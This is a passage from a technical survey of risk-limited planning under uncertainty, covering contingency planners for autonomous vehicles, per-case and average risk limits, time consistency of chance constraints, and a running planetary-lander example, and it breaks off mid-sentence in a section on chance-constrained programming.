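In 100 simulated trips through each of two intersections, the contingency planner reached the goal 97% and 95% of the time, compared with 93% and 92% for a planner that used one trajectory for all cases. These percentages are not comparable with those of Nair and colleagues, who count individual planning problems rather than whole trips. The contingency planner was far too slow for a car that replans every half second. Its slowest computation in each trip averaged 14.1 seconds at one intersection and 6.84 at the other, compared with 3.05 and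 4.65 for the single-trajectory planner. Part of the computation time comes from modeling other vehicles as polygons, because the optimizer must then choose which side of each one to pass.

Branching after half a second is less risky than the lander example suggests, because the car carries out only the shared step, which respects the limits in every case. Ren and colleagues prove that the whole trip meets the 5% limit if the planner finds a plan at every step. But the planner may not find one, because the next shared step must again suit every case and there may be no such step. In the trips that failed, the car tended to move aggressively early on and then run out of permitted plans. Mustafa and colleagues saw the same overconfidence when they branched too early.

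Equal limits left most of the allowed risk unused. Ren and colleagues checked the completed trips against 10,000 sampled movements of the other vehicles and found a collision rate of 0%, although the limit was 5%.

Equal limits have one advantage for a car that replans. A plan with a 5% risk of failure in each case has a 5% risk overall, however new evidence changes the probabilities of the cases. A plan that fails 1% of the time in one case and 41% in the other also meets a 5% limit when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but if new evidence shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2, its risk rises to 9% and the planner has to abandon it. Ren and colleagues use the stability of equal limits to prove that a more cautious version of their planner can always find a plan that meets the limit, provided that its predictions sharpen steadily enough. The predictions in the intersection tests did not sharpen steadily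 enough, and the cautious planner completed 85% of trips at one intersection and none at the other.

### Waiting until the case is clear

A simpler approach is to wait until the agent can identify the hidden case and then switch to a prepared response. Zheng and colleagues call this reactive planning, and they call planning with a trunk and branches proactive. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, where the priority is to stop safely. Branching is increasingly common for uncertainty about other drivers, whose intentions become clear gradually. A reactive planner needs little computation while driving, but it cannot prevent a collision once the vehicle has reached a state from which every control leads to one.

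The two approaches work well together. A branching planner looks only a few seconds ahead, so its designers can require every branch to end in a state from which a reactive controller could keep the car safe indefinitely.

A planner that waits also needs a rule for when a case is clear enough to act on. Zheng and colleagues mention a probability of 95% as an illustration. A "firm" radar reading meets this threshold for the lander, since the probability of firm ground is then 97.3%. The direct descent that follows has a risk of 1.51%, compared with 1% on ground that is actually firm. A planner using a 95% threshold may ignore a case with a probability of up to 5%, which is more than the lander's entire risk budget.

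Branching planners also differ in how they use the case probabilities. In Zheng and colleagues' general formulation, every branch has to satisfy the safety constraints and the probabilities affect only the objective function, so the planner has no risk to divide among the cases. Other methods penalize the worst outcomes through conditional value at risk, or use neural networks to generate the possible futures. Another group of methods treats other drivers as players in a game who respond to what the car does.

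### Cases that separate at different times

Planning with a single branching time means assuming that the car learns everything at once. For example, a cyclist and a pedestrian ahead may each stop or continue, which gives four combinations, and the cyclist's intention may become clear two seconds before the pedestrian's. If the planner branches as soon as the cyclist's intention is clear, its plans depend on the pedestrian's intention before the car can tell what it is, but waiting until both are clear leaves what the car has learned about the cyclist unused in the meantime.

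*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each source of uncertainty its own branching time. In this example, all four trajectories would be identical until the cyclist's intention is clear. They would then split into two pairs, and the trajectories in each pair would be identical until the pedestrian's intention is clear. The planner has to estimate in advance the branching times and the order in which the uncertainties will be resolved, but it can revise these estimates whenever it replans.

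In 100 randomized encounters among three agents, the version with several branching times succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 66% for the version with one. Where both succeeded, the version with several had 15% lower cost and changed its controls 26% less. Its average solving time per step was also shorter, at 0.46 seconds instead of 1.72, despite the more complicated tree. This is probably because the new solver handles the combinations in parallel and gradually brings their shared segments into agreement.

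The increase from 66% to 94% is strong evidence that the shape of the tree matters when intentions emerge at different times, but not evidence about risk allocation, because the planner enforces its constraints in every combination and uses the probabilities only to weight the cost.

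## Limiting risk in every hidden case instead of on average

A limit on average risk can still allow a high risk in one hidden case. Without radar, the lander's best plan crashes 11% of the time on soft ground, and radar does not reduce that figure. With radar, the best plan descends directly after every "firm" reading and after 47.4% of "soft" ones. On soft ground the radar reads "firm" 10% of the time, so the lander descends directly with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 52.6% and crashes with probability 1% + 0.526 × 19% = 11%.

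The two figures match because the risk on firm ground is 1% whatever the lander does, so any plan that uses the whole 3% budget must have an 11% risk on soft ground.

| Plan | Crash, firm ground | Crash, soft ground | Average crash risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under a 3% average limit | 1% | 11% | 3% | 9.45 |
| Direct only after "firm" | 1% | 2.9% | 1.38% | 8.96 |
| Best under a 3% limit in each case | 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 8.97 |

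The third plan is the same as the second, except that it also descends directly after 0.6% of "soft" readings. Limiting risk in each case therefore lowers the value by about 5%. Without radar, it lowers the value much more, from 8.1 to 6.4, because the lander may then descend directly only 10.5% of the time on any ground.

If the lander may not randomize, both 3% limits lead to "direct only after firm". At 5%, the two limits lead to different policies even without randomization, because the average limit permits "always direct", which crashes 20% of the time on soft ground.

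### What each limit assumes

An average limit needs a prior, meaning a probability for each hidden case before any observation. A limit in each case needs only the list of cases and the risks within each one. It is equivalent to an average limit that must hold under every possible prior:

$$\max_s r_s \le \Delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_s b(s)\,r_s \le \Delta \ \text{ for every prior } b,$$

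where $r_s$ is the plan's failure probability in case $s$. The worst prior puts all its weight on the riskiest case. A plan that meets the limit in each case therefore still meets it if the prior is wrong.

The average limit is reasonable when the prior comes from good data and the cases vary independently from one use to the next. If 1,000 landers go to 1,000 unrelated sites, the best plan under the average limit should cause about 30 crashes. If they all go to the same plain, the ground is soft for all of them or for none, so the same plan causes about 10 crashes with probability 80% and about 110 with probability 20%. "Direct only after firm" causes about 10 or 29, which is much easier to defend to the landers' funders.

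One weakness of a limit in each case is that it gives an extremely unlikely case the same protection as a common one. If the list included a one-in-a-million kind of ground on which even a slow descent crashed 5% of the time, no plan would meet a 3% limit.

The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the cases, even when nothing physical changes. Suppose they split soft ground into two equally common kinds, and a direct descent crashes 39% of the time on one and 1% on the other. The average over soft ground is still 20%, but "direct only after firm" now has a 4.8% risk on the worse kind, which exceeds the limit.

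Aviation regulators limit both the average risk and the risk in hidden cases. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule for large airplanes, covers latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, so a crew flying with one is in a hidden case. Every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" overall, meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. When a catastrophe could result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, designers must also show that the average probability of the catastrophe is "remote" given that any single latent failure has already occurred. "Remote" is a looser standard that allows several occurrences over the life of a number of airplanes. The rule also caps the combined probability of the relevant latent failures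 at 1 in 1,000.

A separate provision requires designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they stay hidden. The FAA waives this requirement if the system still meets the ordinary limits with the latent failure's probability set to 1, which is the worst prior in the formula above.

The lander could similarly combine a 3% limit on average risk with an 8% limit in each case. It could then make a direct descent after 29.8% of "soft" readings, with a value of 9.27 and an average risk of 2.4%. This seems a sensible compromise when the designers trust the prior somewhat, but not enough to accept an 11% risk on soft ground.

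### Planning without a prior

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies planning when several models of the world are plausible but their probabilities are unknown. A multi-environment POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model throughout, and the agent needs a single policy with the best possible worst-case performance across the set.

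One paper uses the example of protecting an endangered bird from feral cats. One expert thinks a small bird population has a 60% chance of staying small even if rangers control the cats, while another puts the chance at 20%. Averaging the two estimates would require judging which expert to trust.

The solution method treats the problem as a game in which nature picks the prior that is worst for the agent, and the agent picks a random mixture of plans that does well against every prior. Once the planner has a sufficient set of candidate plans, a linear program finds both the prior and the mixture.

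Bovy and colleagues measured how much reward this caution gives up, using a robot on a three-by-three grid with two rocks, one valuable and one worthless. A robot that knew which rock was valuable earned 16.31 or 17.65, depending on the rock. The robust policy guaranteed 15.55 without that knowledge, so guarding against both cases gave up little reward here. A robot that planned for the wrong rock earned −0.84 or −1.35. The bigger problem is computation time, since with four rocks, finding the robust policy took 65 times as long as solving the four cases separately.

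Without a prior, the agent cannot form a single belief across the models. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) have the agent keep a separate belief for each model and delete any model under which an observation is impossible. They prove that with $n$ models the agent never needs to mix more than $n$ deterministic plans. In one of their examples with two models, an even mixture of two actions guarantees an expected reward of 0.75, although neither action is best in either model.

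They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary POMDP planning over a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm solved a five-step problem with 574 states and 35 possible starting cases in 784 seconds, while the method of Bovy and colleagues did not finish within an hour. Even so, the longest plans it found had seven steps.

Other robust methods guard against a stronger opponent. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) lets the environment choose new transition probabilities at every step, and covers risk measures such as conditional value at risk as well as the average. Brice and colleagues object that allowing these changes can be needlessly conservative when the true model is fixed. In the lander example, such an opponent could make the ground firm during the radar reading and soft at touchdown. "Direct only after firm" would then crash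 with probability 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%, and the radar would be useless.

The multi-environment methods maximize worst-case reward and have no separate limit on failure. A designer could use them to minimize the lander's worst-case crash probability, but the resulting policy would be to descend slowly every time. Pursuing value while keeping the risk in each case under a limit is a different problem.

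### Finding out which case holds, or making it irrelevant

An agent that faces a risk limit in each case can either gather evidence until it knows which case it is in or change the situation so that one action works in all of them. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) studies this choice when both options use the same limited resource.

In the example, a rescue robot is 200 meters underground with 14% of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either a methane leak or smoke from a fire, and each calls for a different response. Running a gas analyzer would use 6% of the battery and identify the problem. Forcing open the ventilation doors would also use 6%, and the robot could then leave through the main shaft in either case. It cannot do both and still reach the surface.

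Suppose the lander has enough fuel for one extra maneuver. It can hover for a second radar reading, with errors independent of the first, or fly to a nearby rock outcrop. The flight carries a 1% risk, but a direct descent onto the outcrop crashes 1% of the time whatever the surrounding ground is like. With risk limited to 3% in each case, the second reading raises the best value only from 8.97 to 8.98, because the two readings often disagree. Flying to the outcrop gives a value of 10 at a total risk of 1.99%. Better information may therefore be worth little when a safer place is within reach, though the comparison would change if the outcrop were farther away.

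A POMDP planner can already find such actions if its model includes them. Guo and Wang acknowledge that earlier frameworks capture the effect incidentally. Their work adds an explicit choice between the two routes and a way to work out when each is still available.

### The smallest resource level that is enough

Recovery succeeds if the agent stops in time and commits to a plan that works for the true fault from the state it has reached. Let $\mathcal{E}^*(b)$ be the lowest worst-case failure probability that any method can achieve when it starts with resources of at least $b$. The smallest sufficient level is

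$$B^*_\delta = \inf\{b \ge 0 : \mathcal{E}^*(b) \le \delta\}.$$

Below this level, no method can keep the failure probability within $\delta$ for every fault. Guo and Wang call it the Last Identifiable Margin.

When each test has a definite result under each fault and the agent never returns to an earlier situation, a recursion gives the exact risk limit needed to recover without error. If one recovery plan works for all the remaining faults, that limit is the risk of the least risky such plan. Otherwise, for each action, the recursion adds the action's risk to the limit needed afterward and takes the largest total across the possible outcomes. The required limit is the smallest of these totals across all actions.

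Suppose the mine robot needs 7% of its battery to leave through the ventilated shaft, 5% to deal with methane, and 9% to deal with a fire. Opening the doors requires 6% + 7% = 13%. Running the analyzer requires 6% + 9% = 15% in the worst case. The smallest sufficient level is therefore 13%, and a robot with 14% can guarantee recovery only by opening the doors.

### How much evidence the agent needs

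With noisy observations, Guo and Wang prove a lower bound on the evidence needed to separate two faults, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $g$ be the probability, when $\theta$ is true, that the agent stops in a situation where one recovery plan works for both. Then

$$\sum_{h,a} q_\theta(h,a)\,D(h,a) \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}(1-\delta-g,\ \delta) \quad \text{if } g < 1-2\delta,$$

and the bound is zero for larger $g$. Here $q_\theta(h,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and $D(h,a)$ measures how differently the two faults distribute the resulting observation (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The function on the right is the same divergence for two yes-or-no events:

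$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

When $\theta$ is true, the agent must have probability at least $1-\delta-g$ of choosing a plan that works for $\theta$ but not for $\theta'$. When $\theta'$ is true, choosing such a plan is a failure, so the probability of choosing one can be at most $\delta$. The agent's behavior can differ this much between the two cases only if its observations differ enough.

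Suppose the lander had to choose the right descent with 97% reliability on either kind of ground. The bound is then 3.27, and each radar reading contributes 1.76 toward it, so the lander needs at least 1.86 readings on average. If it could reach the outcrop half the time, that minimum would fall to 0.55 readings, and if it could reach the outcrop at least 94% of the time, it would need none.

The bound is necessary but not sufficient. A lander that takes two readings, and a third only if they disagree, makes the wrong choice 2.8% of the time and uses 2.18 readings on average.

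### A planner with a failure limit for each fault

Computing the smallest sufficient level exactly is impractical in noisy problems. Guo and Wang's planner, Risk-Budgeted Compatibility Planning, uses estimates instead:

1. Keep a list of the faults that are still plausible given the evidence. The list must contain the true fault with probability at least $1-\delta_c$.
2. Search plans up to a fixed depth, estimating success, failure and remaining resources under each fault. Discard any plan that another matches or beats on every measure.
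3. Keep only the plans whose estimated failure probability is within the limit for every fault on the list, and choose the one with the highest worst-case success.
4. If no plan qualifies, use a fallback already certified for every fault on the list. If there is no such fallback, take the least risky option.

The planner also estimates whether it has enough resources left to tell each pair of faults apart or to make one recovery work for both. If not, it switches to the certified fallback.

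If $\delta_r$ is the limit on estimated risk, the true failure probability is at most $\delta_r + \delta_c$ by the union bound. A failure can occur while the true fault is on the list, with probability at most $\delta_r$, or after the planner has wrongly excluded it, with probability at most $\delta_c$.

For example, the lander might drop soft ground from its list after two "firm" readings. Soft ground produces two such readings 1% of the time, so a lander with a 3% limit would have 2% left for estimated risk. Adding the two risks is cautious because it counts every wrong exclusion as a crash, while a direct descent on soft ground crashes only 20% of the time. However, the guarantee depends on accurate risk estimates, and it does not cover the last resort in step 4, whose risk may exceed the limit.

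### Tests in two simulated domains

Guo and Wang tested the planner on two abstract problems. In one, an agent repairs a cluster of computer services with an unknown fault. It can trace the cause or switch to a standby database that works whichever service has crashed. In the other, a robot with unknown damage crosses a grid. It can run diagnostics or take a well-lit corridor that is passable with either faulty sensors or faulty motors. Each problem had a deterministic version and a version with random losses of resources. The failure limit was 10% for every fault, and any method that exceeded it was disqualified.

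The experiments compared the new planner with six baselines: immediate fallback, two kinds of diagnostic procedure, a worst-case POMDP planner, a POMDP planner that reapplies its limit as the plan unfolds, and a planner that subtracts a penalty for failure. The new planner met the risk limit in all four settings. Its score, which summarizes success under the worst fault across different resource levels, exceeded that of the best qualifying baseline by 0.155 to 0.351 in three settings but by only 0.007 in the fourth.

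The penalty-based planner had the highest success score (0.91) in the grid problem with random losses, but it failed 32% of the time under the worst fault. A heavier penalty would presumably have reduced that failure rate, but one penalty weight cannot enforce a separate limit for each fault. The two diagnostic procedures failed 25% to 40% of the time in the settings with random losses because they used up resources on tests without checking that a safe recovery was still possible.

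In the most informative test, Guo and Wang substituted sham actions for the ones that make one recovery work for several faults. The sham actions cost the same but left the faults as incompatible as before. The score fell by 0.121 to 0.343, exactly as much as when the useful actions were removed. This is good evidence that the benefit came from changing the situation rather than from having more actions to search.

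It is weaker evidence that the planner would help elsewhere, since Guo and Wang built both domains to contain such actions. They also report that the worst-case POMDP planner never used these actions. A worst-case planner that has the same actions available and searches deeply enough should use them, so part of its worse performance may come from how they set up the baseline.

Tracking only the scarcest resource can also make the planner perform worse. In the grid problem, where the robot used battery power for sensing and time for movement, the version that did this scored 0.032 to 0.122 lower than the version that tracked each resource separately. In the computer-services problem, the two versions performed almost identically.

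## Whether the limit applies once or after every observation

The lander's best plan with radar has a total crash risk of 3%, but a risk of 7.2% after a "soft" reading. Suppose the onboard computer plans again when that reading arrives, with the same 3% limit. It can no longer average the risk with the lower risk after a "firm" reading, so it cuts the probability of a direct descent from 47.4% to 15.2%, even though the original plan had already accounted for a soft reading.

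If the risk limit applies only at the start, the planner checks it once, against the average risk over everything the agent may later observe. If it applies after every observation, it must hold again at each new belief.

| Rule | Risk after "soft" | Direct descents after "soft" | Total risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% at the start | 7.2% | 47.4% | 3% | 9.45 |
| 3% after every reading | 3% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 9.12 |
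| 3% after every reading and coin flip | 1% | none | 1.38% | 8.96 |

The third rule also treats the result of a coin flip as an observation. If a lander gets a "soft" reading and its coin then comes up "direct", it faces a 14.2% risk, so this rule forbids the flip.

If the lander may not randomize, all three rules lead to the plan in the last row. They differ again at a 5% limit, because a limit applied at the start permits a direct descent after either reading, a plan with a value of 10, while the other two rules still forbid a direct descent after "soft".

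### Why replanning changes the plan

A sequence of planning problems is time consistent if the agent never has reason to revise the plan it made at the start. *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) explains that ordinary planning has this property as long as each decision depends on the current state, because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on what might have happened instead.

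A limit on a probability breaks this property. The failure probability is an average over all the states the agent might reach, and the average changes once the agent knows which state it has reached. Carpentier and colleagues call keeping the same limit at every replanning a "naive" modeling choice. They show that consistency returns if decisions also depend on the whole probability distribution over states, but that is far more information than a practical planner can handle.

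A later paper, *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022), uses only one extra number for each limit, the remaining allowance, which the agent carries forward. The allowance starts at Δ and may rise or fall with each piece of news, as long as the changes average to zero. At the end it must be at least 1 if the plan failed and at least 0 if it did not. The lander's 3% becomes 1.51% after "firm" and 7.23% after "soft", which still average to 3% when weighted by their probabilities.

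A lander that stores the 7.23% and replans with it gets its original plan back. The planner chooses actions and changes in the allowance together, using dynamic programming over pairs of state and allowance.

Storing the penalty per unit of risk instead of the risk allowance does not work. The lander's penalty is 30.4 at the start, but after a "firm" reading a 3% limit no longer binds, so the penalty for that limit is zero. After a "soft" reading, the two descents are tied at a penalty of 30.4, so the penalty alone cannot recover the 47.4% mixture. More generally, Carpentier and colleagues point out that the right penalty depends on the starting state and the limit, so a penalty computed at the start need not enforce the same limit from a later state.

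### The rover and the rocky tunnel

Carrying the allowance forward makes the agent stick to its plan, but Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, think the agent often should not.

Their example is a rover that can cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so after it reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. If the limit applies only at the start, the rover still enters tunnel A under the best plan, because the expected cost is 2 when the sensor reports clear ground, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5.

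In half of all runs, the rover knowingly takes a route whose expected cost is above the limit, although another tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The limit here is on expected cost, which equals the probability of failure when failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0. In those terms, the rover has a 50% risk limit but takes a route with an 80% chance of failure.

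They also consider a simplified version where the rover picks a tunnel first, learns more about tunnel A, and can then reconsider. Choosing A throughout is worth 12 and choosing B at once is worth 10. A rover that starts with A and then replans with a fresh limit of 5 abandons A after bad news, so it doesn't make the later moves that were its reason for starting with A. On average it does worse than if it had chosen B at the start, and in their simulation it earned 6.12.

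However, this example is weaker evidence against applying the limit only at the start than it seems, because the 12-point plan and the 10-point plan both have an expected cost of 5. The 10-point plan avoids situations where the rover knows it is over the limit, but it doesn't save any wheels on average.

### A limit that shrinks as the agent takes risks

The alternative proposed by Ho and colleagues gives every history its own allowance. If $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ under the belief at step $t$, the allowance follows

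$$d_0 = \Delta, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. At every history the plan can reach, the expected cost of the rest of the plan must be at most $d_t$.

This allowance shrinks as the agent takes risks and doesn't depend on what the agent observes afterward. Without discounting, an engine burn with a 1% risk leaves the lander 2% for its descent, whatever the radar then reads. Bad news never raises the allowance, whereas in the method of Carpentier and colleagues a reading of "soft" more than doubles it. The rule is still less strict than a worst-case limit, which would forbid any chance of exceeding the allowed cost.

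Ho and colleagues prove that under this rule, if any plan meets the limit, some deterministic plan is optimal. Suppose a plan flips a coin to choose between two actions. Once the coin has landed, the history includes the chosen action, and the rule counts that action's full expected cost. Each action must therefore meet the limit by itself, so the agent can always take the better one. Repeating this at every coin flip removes all the randomness. The last row of the first table applies this rule to the lander.

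They also prove that the rule satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality, meaning that the later part of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the situation in which it begins, which here includes both the belief and the allowance. Since a branch's allowance depends only on its own history, the planner no longer has to decide all the branches together, which was a large part of the difficulty with a limit applied at the start.

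### What the recursive limit costs

ARCS, the planner that Ho and colleagues built for this rule, searches a tree of beliefs and stores the remaining allowance with each belief. It stops when it has a plan that provably stays within the limit forever and is close enough to the best plan. On some problems it may never stop, because such a proof can require an endless search.

They compared it with CGCP, an existing planner that applies a limit at the start, and with a version of CGCP that replans before every action. The table gives the average reward and, in parentheses, the share of runs that broke the recursive limit. In the tiger problem, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks to sample.

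| Problem | Limit at the start | Limit at the start, replanned | Recursive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
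| Larger tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because only ARCS was designed to meet this limit. The high rates in the first column show that plans made under a limit applied only at the start routinely rely on low-risk branches to offset high-risk ones. Replanning lowered the reward in five of the six problems, and in the smallest RockSample problem it also raised the violation rate.

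The lost reward is harder to interpret, because ARCS is a slower solver. In a separate test, Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to have any effect. Within 300 seconds, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 14.9 in the seven-rock problem, while an ordinary POMDP planner guaranteed 23.9. ARCS also fell behind in the tiger problem, but it matched the ordinary planner in the simplified cave and the larger tunnels, so those two rows are the best guide to how much reward is lost to the rule itself.

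In the larger tunnels, the recursive limit lowered the reward by about a third. CGCP took tunnel A about half the time even when it had observed rocks there, while ARCS never took it. The average cost fell from 1.01 to 0.44 under a limit of 1, so this time the caution did prevent damage, but it also left more than half of the allowed cost unused.

### A limit that forbids a safe action

Averaging can also make an agent too careful after good news. Haviv (1996), in *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a limit on expected frequencies can lead to a unique best plan that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. In it, a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time it ends up in a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time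 in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ and chooses between action $a$, which earns $10 per step, and action $b$, which earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time.

Action $b$ is well within the limit by itself, but a plan that includes it has an average risk of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%. The limit therefore forces an agent at $y$ to choose $a$ and give up half its income because of a region it has already avoided.

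The lander would have the same problem if a "soft" reading always forced it to descend directly. That branch would add 3.68 percentage points to the total risk, so a 4.5% limit would leave an allowance of 1.1% after a "firm" reading. The lander would then have to descend slowly on ground that is almost certainly firm, even though a direct descent there carries a risk of 1.51%, about a third of the limit.

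Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle survives if the limit is allowed to change. The original plan remains optimal at $y$ for a limit of

(12.5% − 0.5 × 20%) / 0.5 = 5%.

In their terms, the system has "spent" 7.5 points of its limit on the way to $y$. This is the same calculation as for a branch's allowance in the lander example.

They doubt this reply would satisfy Haviv, and they give their own example of the changed limit producing an absurd result. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time before retirement. Someone who does not win the lottery and does not buy a yacht is broke 20% of the time, which leaves 10 points unused. The changed limit lets a winner take extra risk equal to those 10 points divided by the tiny probability of winning. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the prize. (By their formula, a winner's allowed risk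 of being broke already reaches 100% at 1 in 8.) The limit permits this recklessness because winners are rare, regardless of how much they can afford to lose.

Haviv's remedy was a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run frequency of bad states to stay below the limit with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) had compared such constraints with limits on expected averages. The constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the prize, but no plan in Haviv's own example satisfies it, because half of all runs reach the region with the 20% frequency whatever the agent does. It would be useless for a single landing, since even a slow descent sometimes crashes.

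The recursive limit has a similar weakness. If the agent had to descend directly after a "soft" reading, no plan could meet a 4.5% limit after every observation, and the rule would not specify what to do instead.

Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the risk that a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply to the regions that $a$ and $b$ lead to but not to the one the agent cannot avoid, so the agent could choose $b$. This is sensible at $y$, but no limit then covers the unavoidable risk, so an operator who had promised a 12.5% average would get 15%.

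### Counting unsafe beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that an average does not show how risk is spread over future beliefs. In their earlier example, one branch in three is very dangerous, but the plan still meets its limit. Applying the limit again at every belief where the agent still has to act helps only partly, because each check still averages over the observations that follow.

They replace the average with two numbers. A belief counts as safe if the agent is in a safe state with probability at least $\delta$. The plan must then satisfy

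$$P(\text{every belief along the way is safe}) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

With $\delta = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the plan in the example fails because one of its three beliefs is unsafe. The rule is easy to check by sampling. If the planner samples 100 sequences of observations with $\epsilon = 10\%$, it can reject a plan as soon as 11 of them include an unsafe belief.

The rule applies to the belief the lander holds at touchdown, before any signal shows whether it has crashed. If a safe belief may include at most a 3% chance of a crash and $\epsilon$ is zero, the best deterministic plan is again "direct only after firm". If $\epsilon$ is 26% or more, the lander may descend directly after either reading. But the rule does not account for how unsafe a belief is, so it would also permit a plan that crashed after every "soft" reading. The original objection to averaging therefore applies to this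 rule too, unless $\epsilon$ is close to zero.

The rule does not limit the total risk of a long plan either. An agent may accept a 3% risk at each of 30 steps, for a total risk of 60% if the risks are independent. Zhitnikov and Indelman count this as an advantage, since they object to fixed limits on long plans.

### Charging for violations that happened

All of these rules charge the agent for risks, whether or not anything went wrong. Fleming and Cannon, in *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, charge for actual violations instead. Their controller must keep the number of violations in any window of $T$ steps at or below a fixed number. It works as follows:

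1. Remember which of the last $T$ steps violated the requirement.
2. For each step ahead, count the remembered violations still inside the window, plus every violation the plan has already permitted.
3. If one more would still fit, relax the requirement at that step by a fixed amount. Otherwise enforce it strictly.
4. Find the best controls under these requirements, apply the first one, and start again.

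The count in step 2 is for the worst case, so later observations can only loosen the requirements. Fleming and Cannon use this to prove that if the controller finds a plan at the start, it will always find one, and the limit will hold in every window with certainty. The proof requires disturbances of bounded size, which rules out Gaussian noise, and a region in which a simple feedback law can keep the system safe.

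In a small simulation that allowed at most two violations in any three steps, every run that violated the requirement at the first two steps satisfied it at the third. The average cost was 195.2, compared with 198.3 for a controller that limited the probability of a violation to one third at each step. Because the two limits are not equivalent, the comparison shows only that a controller can take past violations into account without incurring a high cost.

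The incentives differ sharply from those under the recursive limit. If a gamble succeeds, Fleming and Cannon's rule restores the agent's risk allowance, while Ho and colleagues' rule still counts the gamble against it. Fleming and Cannon's rule suits their intended uses, such as limiting fatigue damage in wind turbines and keeping buildings comfortable, where harm accumulates and a better hour can follow a bad one. It suits a lander less well, because a crash leaves no later steps in which to be more careful.

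### Who has to accept the bad reading

A designer who answers for a whole fleet has good reason to apply the limit only once, at the start. With 1,000 landers at unrelated sites, about 260 would read "soft" and 740 "firm". Of these, 19 of the "soft" group and 11 of the "firm" group would crash, which adds up to the 30 crashes the designer agreed to. In the simplified cave, a recursive limit would lower a rover fleet's reward by a sixth without reducing the average damage.

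A flight controller who has to approve one descent after a "soft" reading is in a different position, because the low risk to other landers on firm ground doesn't make this descent any safer. Chong and colleagues cite the operations researcher Alexander Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. People who live near the landing site could make the same argument, especially if nobody consulted them before the reading.

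A passenger who boarded before the reading has a weaker complaint, because they had a 74% chance of facing only a 1.51% risk, and their overall risk was the agreed 3%. But agreeing to 3% overall makes the 7.2% risk fair only if someone explained beforehand that a bad reading would not change the plan.

The two limits can also be combined. If the lander's risk must be at most 3% at the start and at most 5% after any reading, it can descend directly after 30% of "soft" readings, for a value of 9.28 and a total risk of 2.4%. This lowers the value by about 2% but gives the flight controller a ceiling to check on the day. A limit after every observation can still make a free reading appear harmful, by ruling out a plan that would have been acceptable without the reading.

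The arrangement that is hardest to defend has the designer plan with a limit at the start and the onboard computer replan with a fresh limit after each observation. It is easy to create by accident, because a standard replanning loop calls the same planner with the same settings every time. The agent then takes early risks to prepare for later actions that the fresh limit will rule out. The designer can avoid this by storing the remaining risk allowance with the plan, or by making the original plan under the limit that the computer will apply later.

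## Operations research: risk limits and the value of information

Operations researchers have long asked whether a risk limit should apply before or after new information arrives, and the question led to a long dispute about whether chance constraints make sense at all. The method began with Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), who studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the team first modeled the weather as an opponent in a game, which implausibly treated nature as malicious. The supplier, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had a policy of meeting all demand but had failed to do so on several occasions, so the team wrote the policy as a chance constraint, a rule that must hold almost all the time.

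Charnes and Cooper turned this idea into a general method in 1959. Its decision rules, like POMDP policies, let each action depend on earlier observations, but the method left open which probability the limit refers to. Suppose the planner chooses $x$, observes $b_1$, chooses $y(b_1)$, and only then learns $b_2$. If $g \ge 0$ means that the plan meets its requirement, the limit could be either of these:

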